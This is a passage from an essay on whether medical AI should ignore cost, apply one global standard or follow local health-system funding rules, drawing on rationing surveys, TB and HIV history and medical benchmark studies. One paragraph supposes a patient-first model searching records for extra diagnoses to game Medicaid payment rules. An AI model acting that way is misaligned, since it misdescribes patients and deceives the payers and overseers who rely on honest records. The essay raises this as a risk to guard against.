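An AI model has sworn no oath and has no medical licence to lose, so whether Levinsky's argument applies to it depends on where the doctor's duty comes from. Ubel explains it as a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who acts for people who cannot fully look after their own interests. Patients know less than doctors, depend on them, and have a great deal at stake. A car mechanic also knows more than the customer but has only ordinary duties, such as honesty, because the stakes are lower.

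Most of this describes the patient's position and has little to do with the adviser's profession. A woman who describes her chest pain to a chatbot knows as little and risks as much as she would with a doctor. She is less dependent in one respect, since a chatbot that only gives advice can't refuse her a prescription. If the duty carries over, it falls on the developer and the deployer, who choose how the model behaves. Those companies have shareholders, and their customers may include the patient's insurer, which would like to spend less, so their promise of loyalty deserves less trust than a doctor's. That is a reason to hold them to the simple rule of putting the patient first, which outsiders can test by giving the model the same case with and without the payer's name. It is much harder to test whether a model has balanced two parties' interests correctly.

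The argument is stronger when patients consult the model directly. Ubel and Goold (1997), in *Recognizing bedside rationing*, define such rationing to include a doctor's failure to recommend a service that would be in the patient's best medical interests, provided the doctor controls the decision. A chatbot usually doesn't control which treatments a patient gets, but a patient who has never heard of a drug can't ask for it. If the chatbot leaves the drug out because it is poor value, the health system can't apply its own rule, including any exception that might have covered her. She might also have paid for the drug herself, and the system's threshold doesn't govern how she spends her own money. What an AI should say about treatments the system won't fund is a separate question, but failing to mention them is hard to reconcile with loyalty to the patient.

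The comparison with a lawyer fails because a court has an opposing side and a judge, whereas one AI model may advise every patient in a hospital, including patients competing for the same bed. Suppose a scanner has 20 free slots a day and the model recommends scans for 60 people, all of whom would benefit. Each recommendation is correct, but the hospital can follow only a third of them. Unless someone has made a rule, the slots go to whoever asked first or complained loudest. Hurst and Danis describe an intensive care unit with ten patients and five nurses. When one patient becomes so ill that he needs a nurse to himself, another nurse has to take on three patients. Considering one patient at a time gives no basis for deciding which three should share a nurse. Levinsky's division of labour works only if somebody else has actually set the limits.

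### Why Ubel wants doctors to ration

Ubel doubts that anybody else can set them well enough. Suppose a health plan wants to spend less on reflux drugs like omeprazole, but its doctors have all vowed never to consider cost. If the plan requires patients to try a cheaper drug first, it has to record who has already tried it, including under a previous insurer. It needs exceptions for patients who can't take the cheaper drug and for those with a bacterial infection that calls for the expensive one. If it also exempts people with severe symptoms, it must define "severe", hear appeals and check for abuse. It would have to do similar work for other conditions.

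A simpler rule, that a specialist must approve each prescription, failed at one institution where Ubel worked. The gastroenterologists got so tired of the telephone calls that they told their colleagues to write down that they had approval. Oregon listed the services that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, would and would not cover there. The state would still pay if a patient had several conditions below the funding line, so doctors looked for additional diagnoses. According to Ubel, the plan had not saved any money. Practice guidelines, financial incentives and feedback on a doctor's spending avoid some of this bureaucracy, but they reduce beneficial care only if doctors are willing to give their own patients slightly less than the best. Ubel wants a mixture of administrative limits and bedside judgement, and accepts that bedside judgement has moral drawbacks.

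Software weakens the practical part of this argument. A computer can check a patient's earlier prescriptions and apply forty exceptions with almost no effort, so a health plan could put its limits in a detailed published rule and let the adviser advocate for the patient, which is the arrangement Levinsky wanted. But software could also make it far easier to game the rule. A model designed to serve only patients might search every record in Oregon for the extra diagnosis that brings payment, and a rule that holds up against a few inventive doctors might fail against such a search. Levinsky's lawyer has to keep to the law, and a patient-first AI would similarly need to be barred from misdescribing the patient.

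No rule can cover every patient, however. Hurst and Danis describe a woman with heart disease and advanced breast cancer. The heart guideline recommends a statin, but she may not live long enough to benefit much from it. They would let clinicians decide such cases under six conditions, including that clinicians follow the same process each time, leave it open to inspection and review it as they learn. An AI could be consistent more easily than a ward of doctors. It would also answer the complaint in *Bedside Rationing by Physicians* that most doctors lack the time and expertise to calculate costs and benefits properly.

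The charge of discrimination is harder to answer. Weiner and Rice predict that case-by-case rationing will worsen existing disparities in care. A biased model would repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installed it, not just in one practice as a biased doctor would. Investigators could at least rerun the model's decisions to find the pattern.

### How often doctors already do it

In general, doctors do not follow Levinsky's principle. For *Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians* (2016), Sheeler, Mundell and colleagues wrote to 3,872 randomly selected American physicians in 2012 and received 2,541 replies. Without using the word "ration", they asked how often the doctor had refrained from using each of ten services, from blood tests to dialysis, because of its cost to the health system, even though it would have been best for the patient. In the previous six months,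 53.1% of respondents had done so at least once. They most commonly held back prescription drugs (48.3%) and MRI scans (44.5%), and much less commonly referral to intensive care (10.9%). Even if no non-respondents had ever rationed, the overall figure would be about 35%.

The American questions came from an earlier survey of 656 general internists (43% of those approached) in Norway, Switzerland, Italy and the United Kingdom. Researchers elsewhere have asked similar questions, including de Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues (2021) in *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*. The Swedish and German figures below come from *Clinical Priority Setting and Decision-Making in Sweden*, and the Danish one from *Bedside rationing by general practitioners*.

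| Doctors surveyed | What they reported |
|---|---|
| United States, all specialties | 53% had rationed in the past six months |
| Four European countries, general internists | 56% had rationed in the past six months |
| Sweden, physicians | 53% had rationed in the past six months |
| Germany, intensive care and cardiology | 77% rationed at least occasionally |
| Netherlands, internal medicine | Nearly two thirds had rationed at some point |
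| Denmark, general practitioners | 90% had weighed cost against quality in the past month |

The definitions differ too much to rank the countries, and all the figures rely on doctors' own accounts. What doctors admit to also depends heavily on the wording. Sheeler and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three statements about their daily work. When the statement mentioned a responsibility for "wise financial resource stewardship", 88% agreed, compared with 22% when it mentioned a responsibility to "ration". Of the doctors who strongly disagreed that they should sometimes deny certain patients costly, beneficial services for the sake of others, 48% had withheld something because of cost in the previous six months.

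None of this makes bedside rationing right, and some of it supports Levinsky. In the four-country survey, 37% of doctors said they sometimes didn't tell patients about the expensive alternative, and 70% named being over 85 as a criterion for rationing. Very old patients often have less to gain from treatment, so the second figure doesn't prove that doctors value them less. But an outsider can't tell which reason a doctor acted on, and that was Levinsky's complaint. A developer also can't produce a patient-first AI just by training it to imitate doctors, because the model would learn their omissions too, with nothing to mark which were about money.

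Doctors can feel pressure to ration even when they perceive little scarcity. *Physicians' views on resource availability and equity*, which draws on the same four-country survey, reports that Swiss doctors perceived the least scarcity, scoring 4.2 on a 44-point scale against 9.4 in the United Kingdom. Yet 65% of the Swiss doctors had felt pressure to ration, a slightly higher share than in the United Kingdom.

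### Where the savings go

In "Why saying no to patients in the United States is so hard" (1986), the philosopher Norman Daniels argued that refusing treatment is easier to justify in some health systems than in others. A British doctor who withheld a treatment of small benefit worked within a fixed national budget, so the doctor could tell the patient that the money saved would go to someone with a stronger claim. An American doctor usually could not say that, because the saving might become a hospital's surplus or an insurer's profit and perhaps help no other patient.

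Daniels (1987), in *The ideal advocate and limited resources*, argues that doctors can limit costs and still be advocates for their patients if two conditions hold. The system must be closed, so that savings go to higher-priority care for other people, and its priorities must be just. Under these conditions, neither the doctor's own interests nor any opinion of the patient's worth affects the decision. Daniels thus shares two of Levinsky's fears but does not conclude that doctors must ignore cost. Hurst and Danis also require reciprocity, meaning that the patient who gives something up must be someone who could benefit when others do the same.

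The United States still has a largely open system. *Outsourcing the No in Health Care* (Koller, 2024) describes how employers and public programmes handed insurers the job of refusing care. By 2024, private plans covered half of the people in Medicare, and managed care plans covered over three quarters of those in Medicaid. An AI that recommended less care on behalf of such a plan would ask patients to make a sacrifice without being able to tell them who benefits.

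The earlier formula can take account of this. Let f be the share of a saving that reaches other patients' care. The net health benefit of treating someone is then

p × B − (1 − p) × H − f × C/k

The medicine gives the man at 15% an expected gain of 0.01075 QALYs. At a threshold of $25,000 per QALY, the $500 would produce 0.02 QALYs if all of it reached other patients. Refusing him the medicine therefore improves the population's health only if f is above about 54%. The AI should advise against the medicine in a closed system, but recommend it in a system where only half the saving reaches other patients.

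The value of f will often be unavailable to an AI, so it matters which mistake is worse. If the model ignores cost and the budget turns out to be closed, the population loses 0.00925 QALYs, or a little over three days of healthy life. If it counts the cost in full and none of the saving reaches anyone, the man loses about four days. These losses are nearly equal, so the arguments from trust favour the patient. At a threshold of $2,000, however, ignoring cost could lose other people 91 days of healthy life to gain the man four, and refusal is the better choice if at least 4.3% of the money reaches other patients. Levinsky wrote for a rich country, and the case for ignoring cost is much weaker in a poor one, even if much of the saving never reaches other patients.

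Some writers think Daniels asks too much. Rand and Persad (2019), in *Are Medicaid Closed Formularies Unethical?*, would let a state Medicaid programme refuse some drugs if it spent the savings on anything socially valuable, such as early education or cash payments to families. Buchanan (2023), in *Managed Care*, rejects the charge that insurers make doctors betray a duty to each patient by pressing them to ration. Even a closed budget doesn't guarantee that the money is used well. If the NHS takes the money a doctor saves and spends it on a new medicine at £35,000 per QALY, it may buy less health than the patient gave up.

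Daniels's argument also has the awkward consequence that two patients with the same illness at the same hospital could get different advice from the same AI, because one patient's insurer returns its savings to patient care and the other's pays them out to shareholders. The patient-first view avoids this because the AI would give both patients the more generous advice.

This view is harder to defend when the patient pays. Ubel notes that a doctor who chooses a cheaper drug to save the patient's own money may not be rationing, and should ask how the patient wants to spend it. Even in the four European countries, all with universal coverage, *Physicians' views on resource availability and equity* found that 46% of doctors had seen a problem go untreated because a patient couldn't afford their share of the cost. If a family would have to sell its livestock to buy a $500 medicine, an AI that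 recommends the drug "without regard to cost" leaves out something that matters to the patient.

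## The view that medical AI should apply one standard everywhere

Defenders of a single standard hold that two people with the same disease should get the same recommendation wherever they live, and that no model should recommend lesser care to suit a national budget. This goes further than asking an AI to serve only the patient it is advising. Such an AI may still give different advice in Boston and in rural Haiti, because what is best for a patient depends partly on what care that patient can reach and pay for.

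Supporters of a single standard give both moral and scientific reasons. If a Haitian's life is worth as much as an American's, birthplace can't justify offering the Haitian worse care, and a drug that kills a bacterium in one country will kill it in another. They also worry that advice fitted to a poor country's budget can present a disease as untreatable when the treatment is only unaffordable, so that nobody lobbies ministers or drug companies to make it affordable. Something close to this happened with tuberculosis in the 1990s.

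### "Untreatable" tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is an airborne bacterial infection that a combination of drugs usually cures in six to nine months. Multidrug-resistant strains survive the two most important of those drugs, so patients need "second-line" drugs for up to two years. When such strains broke out in New York in the late 1980s, health officials stopped them by using laboratory tests to find which drugs still worked, treating patients with second-line drugs, and having staff watch patients take their pills.

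*Double Standards in Global Health* (Nicholson, Admay and colleagues, 2016) describes how WHO gave poor countries different advice on drug-resistant TB between 1993 and 2002. For most of that period, WHO cited cost and told them to concentrate on preventing resistance, not to treat people who already had resistant TB. In 1997 its South-East Asian office acknowledged that only second-line drugs could work, noted that many countries couldn't afford them, and described the disease as "often untreatable".

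Some of the advice was bad medicine on any budget. Patients whom the standard four drugs had failed were to receive the same four again plus streptomycin. If the bacteria already resist the first four, only streptomycin is working, and the bacteria can soon become resistant to that too. For Peruvian patients who still weren't cured, WHO recommended a fixed course that cost less than a fifth of the treatment suggested for Europe and involved no testing for resistance. It cured 48% of them. The charity Partners In Health adapted the New York approach to a slum in Lima and cured 66% of all the patients it enrolled. This showed that poor patients could be cured, but outside money paid for the treatment, so it didn't show that Peru could afford it.

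WHO's estimate of the cost was also far too high. Its director-general spoke of up to $250,000 per patient, assuming two years in hospital. A year later, an analysis of American data put the cost of treating patients at home at $6,000 to $8,000. WHO, governments and charities then pooled their orders for second-line drugs. *Community-based treatment of advanced HIV disease* (Farmer, Léandre and colleagues, 2001) reports that prices fell by up to 98%.

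### The case for HIV prevention first

Economists had a better argument about HIV. By 2000, combinations of antiretroviral drugs had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries, but most cost more than $10,000 a year and patients had to take them for life. A *Lancet* paper by Elliot Marseille and James Kahn of the University of California, San Francisco, with Paul Hofmann, compared treatment with prevention in sub-Saharan Africa (summarised in UCSF, 2002). They estimated that treatment would cost $350 per DALY averted, using the lowest price an Indian manufacturer had offered for a year's drugs, adding nothing for staff or tests, and assuming that patients took every pill. Six kinds of prevention, including safe blood supplies and drugs to stop mothers infecting their babies, averaged $12.50 per DALY. At those rates, $1 million would avert about 2,900 DALYs if spent on treatment and 80,000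 if spent on prevention. Donors had promised the new global AIDS fund only a fifth of what it would need each year, so Marseille thought that choosing between the two was unavoidable.

UPI's *AIDS prevention touted over treatment* (2002) quotes the pharmacologist Vincent Idemyor's objection that Marseille and his colleagues were in effect saying that more than 25 million infected Africans should die. But Marseille and his colleagues could also appeal to equal worth, because their unit counts a healthy year the same whoever gains it, including people who would avoid infection through prevention but could not be identified.

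Paul Farmer, a physician with Partners In Health, had already set out the opposing case. Farmer, Mukherjee and colleagues (2001) described a clinic in rural Haiti that gave free antiretroviral drugs to about 60 people with advanced disease, while community health workers watched them take each dose. Treatment worked well for 59 of the first 60 patients, and 18 of the 21 whose blood was tested had no detectable virus. Farmer and his colleagues argued that education and condoms had done little for the poorest people, whose risk came more from poverty and sexual inequality than from ignorance. Treatment brought people in for testing and reduced the amount of virus they could pass on. It also kept parents alive, and the economists had left out the cost of orphaning their children. Experts had made the same mistake in 1973, when they expected rifampicin to be too expensive for poor countries,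 where it later became the mainstay of TB treatment.

Farmer and colleagues' own economic argument was weaker. They defended an $800 regimen in Haiti on the grounds that each year of life saved cost no more than two to three times the country's yearly income per person, which was $400. This test closely resembles the GDP rule that health economists now reject. If Haiti's threshold were 24% of income per person, the median that Pichon-Riviere and colleagues estimate for low-income countries, it would be about $96. Spending $800 to gain one year of life would then displace about eight years of healthy life elsewhere.

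WHO's *Bulletin* published several replies. Feachem (2001), in *HAART – the need for strategically focused investments*, agreed that refusing treatment was wrong, but thought that demanding it everywhere at once would put achievable goals at risk. He wanted donors to concentrate on a few districts or small countries and learn from them. In the same round table, three WHO officials called the Haitian success "non-proven", partly because Farmer's team had not reported the full costs. One of the three, Tomris Türmen, later joined officials from UNAIDS and the World Bank in attacking the 28-to-1 comparison in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic* (2002). They wrote that the ratio had been more than 200 to 1 two years earlier and would probably be far lower in another two years.

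### What the fall in drug prices proves

They were right that prices would keep falling. According to *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, the brand-name price of the most common drug combination fell from $10,439 a year in June 2000 to $727 in September 2001. By 2023 the Global Fund (2023), the international fund for AIDS, TB and malaria, could offer a better combination for under $45 a year. 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Driving a decade of change*, attribute the fall to a political campaign that made it possible for generic manufacturers to compete.

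The prevention-first calculation had other faults. One of its six measures was treating other sexually transmitted infections in the general population. *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an essay by the economist Justin Sandefur, points out that of nine trials of this approach, only one, in Tanzania, prevented HIV. The calculation also left out a benefit of HIV treatment, which turned out to stop transmission almost completely. Kahn, Marseille and colleagues (2011) later reviewed treatment as a form of prevention themselves and put its cost at about $600 per person a year.

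None of these faults lies in the threshold. If a year of treatment averts one DALY, as the 2002 comparison implied, treatment at $350 would cost more than the thresholds that Pichon-Riviere and colleagues estimate for the Democratic Republic of the Congo ($87) and Ethiopia ($124), but less than Kenya's ($612). At $45, before counting staff and tests, it would cost less than all three. This comparison is rough because the thresholds are for 2019, but it shows that the right answer can reverse while k stays the same.

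The other assumption was that the budget was fixed. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR, a $15 billion American programme to treat and prevent HIV, of which $10 billion was new money. Sandefur argues that the realistic alternative to much of this spending was no aid at all, in which case treating AIDS patients took little from anyone else's care. The Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?* replies that the decision-makers "got lucky", that the other $5 billion could have been spent on alternatives such as malaria prevention and vaccines, and that analysts could have modelled falling prices for all the options.

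The reply is right about method, because a good outcome doesn't show that comparing options was a mistake, and other expensive treatments have not followed the same path. *Breaking the sound barrier* (2026) finds that monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from living cells, have had the slowest learning curve of any major technology it compares. But advice based on today's price can help keep that price high. Nicholson and colleagues describe how WHO's list of essential drugs began to take cost-effectiveness into account while many health ministries and lenders bought only what was on the list. A drug left off because of its price therefore lost the bulk orders that might have made it cheaper. An AI that never mentioned such a drug in millions of consultations could have the same effect. It could avoid this by giving the price at which its advice would change, which in the Congolese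 example is $87 a year.

The campaign for treatment did not lead to identical care either. The Haitian clinic had no CD4 counts, the blood test that shows how far HIV has damaged the immune system, so it chose patients by weight loss, repeated infections and other signs. In *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*, Ford, Calmy and Mills (2011) attribute the wider expansion of treatment to its simplification and to health workers who took over tasks from doctors. African patients got effective drugs, but not the same schedule of specialist visits and tests as patients at an American clinic.

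### One correct answer in every language

AI researchers often build a single standard into their benchmarks, the sets of test questions they use to score models. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, September 2026) found that most multilingual medical benchmarks translate questions from one language and keep the original correct answers. For example, two benchmarks translate a Spanish medical licensing exam and keep the Spanish doctors' answers without consulting doctors elsewhere. If a model's answer changes with the language, the researchers count the change as an error. Bui and colleagues call this the consistency stance. Researchers usually take this stance because they lack medical test questions in other languages, which is a much weaker reason than Farmer's.

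Some differences between models' answers in different languages are plainly faults, because the language of a question doesn't change how severe an illness is. In one study that Bui and colleagues cite, two models gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and also underestimated the severity of depression.

Researchers who take the opposite view, the adaptation stance, argue that the correct answer can depend on where the patient is. National guidelines differ even when experts read the same studies. American doctors assess fracture risk in osteoporosis from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with about fifty more. A less convincing example is a benchmark that faults models for defaulting to Western drugs in Africa, where about 80% of people rely on herbal medicine for primary care. Such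 wide use is a good reason to ask patients what they are taking, but it doesn't show that the remedies work.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals whether they preferred consistent or adapted answers, but found no study that tested which patients do better with.

| Group | Respondents | Preferred consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Germany | 60 | 65% |
| Medical, Spain | 57 | 53% |
| Medical, United States | 53 | 43% |
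| Language technology, all three countries | 121 | 61% |
| Anthropology, all three countries | 57 | 19% |

Anthropologists clearly favoured adaptation in every country. Among the medical and language-technology groups, only the German medical professionals' answers differed from an even split by more than chance could easily explain. When the researchers asked 11 openly available AI models to answer as members of those two groups, the models chose consistency at least 80% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for asking people.

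The survey provides little evidence about scarcity. Respondents had to choose between answers based only on current science and answers that follow the medical practices of the culture to which the language belongs. Neither option mentioned money, available drugs or national guidelines. A doctor who thinks that clinics in Brussels and Kinshasa should get different advice, though both ask in French, had no option that matched this view. The researchers warn that language is a poor guide to culture, and that their forced choice can't separate medical content from the way a model communicates it. All three countries are rich, and some of the medical respondents had not yet graduated. In the largest group of the 44 substantive comments (13), respondents wanted only the communication to change, not the content.

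### HealthBench in India and Japan

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote the scoring criteria, each of which is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in a poor community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 single-message questions. Its scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

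Two reviewers looked into why the chatbot lost points. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, but the scoring criteria listed fish from American markets. When a woman asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it told her that government hospitals fit it free, but the criteria required American insurance rules and a price in dollars. It also correctly said that Indian law doesn't forbid breastfeeding in public, but the criteria required a mention of American law.

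These answers were better for the women in Mumbai than the ones HealthBench called for. But the questions didn't include the user's location, so a general assistant would have had good reason to mention several countries. The criteria were flawed because they could not account for a chatbot built for one place.

In another of the seven published examples, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and wanted medicine. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Under HealthBench's criteria, it should have mentioned antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs need a prescription in India, but they need one in the United States too. A chatbot may have good reason not to suggest prescription drugs, but that reason would apply in both countries. If evaluators excuse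 the omission as local adaptation, Indian women may never hear of a treatment that American women are told about, which is what Farmer feared. The study also doesn't estimate how much of the low score came from local differences, or assess whether the answers helped the women who received them.

Two papers on Japan show how much local adaptation a medical benchmark can need. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that HealthBench's advice on travel vaccines suited Japan, but criteria that required an American or Russian suicide hotline did not. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for Japan, classified 1,021 criteria by the kind of change they needed. About 46% needed no change or only new wording, 33% needed changes specific to Japan, and the classifiers disagreed about another 14%. The Japan-specific changes affected 36% of the criteria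 on accuracy and 39% of those on completeness, but only 11% of those on communication. Keeping the content and adapting only the communication would therefore have missed most of the Japan-specific changes, even in a rich country.

### Tests that a clinic does not have

The main objection to a single standard is that advice can harm patients when nobody can follow it. In a reply to Farmer, the South African cardiologist Anthony Mbewu argued that diagnosis should include a CD4 count. An AI that enforced this rule in the Haitian clinic would have kept patients who were wasting away waiting for a test the clinic couldn't perform. Farmer's own criteria were open to the same objection, because they included severe shortages of certain blood cells, and the WHO officials doubted that clinics outside capital cities and research projects had the machines to detect these shortages.

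Advice that is hard for a clinic to follow may harm other patients. Suppose a model tells a district hospital to send everyone with a certain kind of headache to the city for a brain scan. The hospital's only ambulance is then away for six hours, while a woman in obstructed labour waits for it. Paying for drugs can also take care away from other patients, though more slowly. Mbewu noted that South Africa's public sector spent $88 per person a year on health care, so antiretrovirals at $350 would have used about as much as it spent on four people in a year.

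People's equal worth doesn't resolve this objection, because the woman in labour has equal worth too. It is a strong reason to move money from rich countries to poor ones, where the same dollar can buy far more health, but an AI's recommendation doesn't move that money.

A defender can reply that the evidence should be universal and the recommendation local. In the earlier formula, the benefit and harm of treatment, B and H, depend largely on biology, while the price C and the threshold k depend on the health system. The probability of disease, p, depends on both the test's accuracy and how common the disease is locally. In the earlier example, a test is right for 90% of ill people and 90% of well people. Where 1% of patients have the disease, a positive result means an 8% chance of being ill. Where 20% have it, the same result means a 69% chance. A model that gave both patients the same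 interpretation would be wrong about at least one of them, even though the test is equally accurate in both places.

| Part of the advice | Should be the same everywhere | Should depend on the place |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | How accurate a test is in similar patients | How common the disease is; which tests are available |
| Treatment | How a drug works; that adding one drug to a failing TB course breeds resistance | Price, stock and staff to supervise it |
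| Safety | That mercury can harm a fetus; which symptoms are urgent | Which fish the market sells; which hospital or hotline to call |
| Priorities | How much health a treatment brings | What the system will pay for it; extra weight for severe illness |

Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of item, so researchers can't yet measure how well models distinguish them. *JHealthBench-L* partly separates them for one country, but its classifiers disagreed, which suggests that many items will be hard to classify.

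Under this approach, WHO could have said in the 1990s that resistant TB was curable with second-line drugs, that most poor countries couldn't buy them at current prices, and that adding streptomycin to a failing course of treatment would make matters worse. A ministry with no money would still have left patients untreated, but it could not have claimed that their disease was incurable. This would not satisfy Nicholson and colleagues, who ask policymakers to reject double standards in the care itself. At the Haitian clinic, Farmer's team took a middle course, working around the lack of a CD4 test but refusing to accept the price of the drugs as a limit. An AI model also has to decide which limits to accept and which to challenge, and it can't decide this from biology.

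## The view that medical AI should follow the local health system

Supporters of local authority argue that a medical AI should apply the funding decisions of the health system where it is used, much as a well-informed local doctor would. Parliaments, ministries, insurers and their advisory committees already make these decisions. Their reason for deferring to them is accountability. At least where there are elections, courts or a free press, a ministry that refuses a drug must answer to both the people who pay for the health service and the people who go without the drug, whereas a software company in another country answers to neither group. Norway gives extra weight to severe illness, and American law bars Medicare from using cost-per-QALY thresholds in its decisions. On this view, a model should follow each country's rule even if its developer would have chosen a different one.

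A local health system's power to set priorities doesn't by itself justify following them, because a general who takes over a health ministry has that power too. The view therefore needs a test of which decisions deserve to be followed. The best-known test is accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels developed with the psychiatrist James Sabin. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a literature review, covered 16 evaluations, 12 of which used this test.

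### Agreeing on how to decide

Several countries began by asking national commissions to write principles for rationing. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, reports the criticism that these principles were too general and unclear to use, and doubts that people agree on any that would settle real disputes. A committee might have to choose between spending $1 million on 20 dying patients, who would gain 0.25 QALYs each (five in total), and spending it on 2,000 people with a mild skin complaint, who would gain 0.01 each (20 in total). Choosing the larger total would settle the matter, but many thoughtful people reject that principle. Almost everyone accepts that the committee should treat people as equals, but they could still disagree about which group to fund.

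Daniels answers that people who disagree about the outcome may still agree on a fair way to reach it. The committee must publish its reasons for each decision, but it need not publish in advance the complete set of rules that advocates of explicit rationing want. Principles can then build up from case to case, much as they do in court. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a fair process: publicity, relevant reasons, appeal and revision, and enforcement.

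The Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab show what each condition requires. Both slightly slow the disease in its early stages, and both can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. NICE rejected them for the NHS, judging the benefit too small for the cost. *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (Marshall, 2026) reports that by July 2026 NICE's committees had met four times about the drugs and the manufacturers were still in talks with NICE.

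Publicity covers the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. In November 2026 the Danish Medicines Council also declined to recommend an Alzheimer's medicine, and the headline of Lassen's report (*Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke medicin mod Alzheimers*, 2026) gives the risk of serious side effects as the reason. In the earlier formula, an objection to cost concerns C/k and an objection to side effects concerns H. A large price cut could reverse a refusal based on cost but not one based on side effects. The reasons matter a great deal to an AI because a model that stored only "not funded" for both countries couldn't give a patient the reason in either one.

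The second condition is that fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting health needs fairly within a budget. Relevant reasons include how much the treatment delays a patient's decline, its side effects, the burden on carers and the cost of the infusions and brain scans. A manufacturer's threat to close a factory is much harder to defend as relevant, which is one reason a threshold that rose as part of a trade deal is controversial.

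Daniels also requires that those affected be able to challenge a decision and that new evidence be able to change it. Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026) reports that Spain dismissed objections from the manufacturers, Eisai and Lilly, and kept both Alzheimer's drugs out of public coverage. Companies can afford to argue their case repeatedly. Under Daniels's condition, a patient's daughter could also be heard, as could people with other illnesses whose care might shrink if Spain paid for the drugs.

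Finally, there must be public or voluntary regulation to make sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions. Otherwise, a committee could explain only its popular decisions.

### Can a fair process approve an unfair result?

Critics doubt that the four conditions are sufficient. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* argues that the relevance condition can't generally separate relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. It rules out bribery and prejudice, but it allows both "these patients have no other hope" and "the money would do more good elsewhere". An insurer could therefore fund a last-chance cancer drug in March, citing the first reason, and refuse a similar drug in September, citing the second. Each decision would look reasonable on its own, but the September patients could fairly complain of unequal treatment.

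Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, makes a more basic objection. A person may sensibly accept a bad month in exchange for several better ones, but a committee that prefers the 2,000 people with the skin complaint makes that kind of trade between different people. The 20 dying patients lose a lot, while each of the others gains a few days at most. Badano thinks this is seriously unfair, and that Daniels's conditions allow too much of it because cost-effectiveness clearly counts as relevant. The conditions also give no rule for weighing cost-effectiveness against other considerations. Badano notes that NICE could appeal to severity, innovation, the end of life, disadvantage or the special claims of children. With so many considerations and no agreed weights, custom and vested interests can determine the result.

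In *Fair process and the redundancy of bioethics*, Ashcroft accuses ethicists who retreat to procedure of neglecting their job, which is to produce the best arguments about what is right. Ashcroft warns that without those arguments, they can reach seriously defective conclusions.

Daniels and Sabin (2008) offer a partial reply in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update on the framework. They hold that general requirements of justice still constrain the decisions, so a discriminatory result is unacceptable however openly it was reached. That doesn't answer Badano, because the dying patients Badano describes lose out without anyone discriminating against them. But a stricter limit on cost-effectiveness would be another principle on which reasonable people disagree, and some institution would have to adopt it. The critics' arguments are good reasons to challenge a committee's decision,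 but they give much weaker support for letting a software company overrule it.

The missing weights do create a practical problem for an AI. Like a new committee member, a model can't work out what a committee would decide from a list of the factors the committee considers, so it needs examples of the committee's actual decisions.

### Bringing in the public

Another complaint is that Daniels and Sabin let officials decide and leave everyone else to appeal afterwards. Daniels did notice that the number of lay members matters. In a study of two Canadian committees on new technologies, the three lay members of the cancer committee were more effective than the single lay member of the cardiac committee.

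Later frameworks go further. In *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Legitimate Health Benefit Package Design*, Baltussen, Jansen and Oortwijn (2021) recommend including people in the discussion of a decision wherever possible, rather than only informing them or asking for their comments. A general patient representative might vote on every drug, while someone with a stake in one drug would join the discussion of that drug without a vote. People can take part from the start, when the health system appoints the committee, chooses its criteria and selects treatments to assess. These early stages matter because a treatment that isn't selected is never considered. In 2021, health authorities in Ghana, Iran, Moldova, Pakistan and Ukraine were using this approach to revise what their systems cover.

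The World Bank's *Open and Inclusive* (2023) applies similar ideas to all of health financing, including taxes and insurance. It adds participation, inclusiveness and accurate information to the older conditions, and bases them all on three principles: equality, impartiality and consistency over time. The insurer that changed its mind between March and September violated the consistency principle unless it could explain the change.

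Consulting the public takes money and skill. In *Précis of the Report Open and Inclusive*, Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan recount that South Africa's treasury answered every public submission on a sugar tax point by point. In the Gambia, officials planning a national insurance scheme meant to consult nurses but invited the nurses' regulator instead of their association. Voorhoeve and colleagues think public participation is better suited to choosing values than to the technical work of applying them. That division also suits an AI, which could do the calculations using a threshold and severity weights that people had debated and adopted.

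### Applying the rules to one patient

Following a health system involves more than looking up its threshold. Suppose a nurse in an invented country, where the health ministry will pay up to $2,000 per QALY, asks a model how to treat a woman with a chronic condition. The options include drugs A ($200) and B ($3,200) from the earlier example, and an older drug, C ($50).

| Step | What the model finds | Advice after this step |
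|---|---|---|
| Health alone | B adds 0.32 QALYs, A adds 0.30 and C adds 0.20 | B |
| Jurisdiction and payer | A public clinic, and the ministry pays | B, if the ministry's rules allow it |
| National guideline | Start with A or B; use C if neither is possible | B, if the ministry's rules allow it |
| Essential medicines list | A and C are on it; the committee left B off because of its price | A |
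| Stock | C is on the shelf; A arrives on Thursday | C until Thursday if switching is safe, then A |
| Threshold | No ruling on a $40 home monitor that adds 0.01 QALYs | No monitor at public expense |
| Record | The list replaced B with A, a shortage delayed A, and the threshold excluded the monitor | The nurse sees the advice and these reasons |

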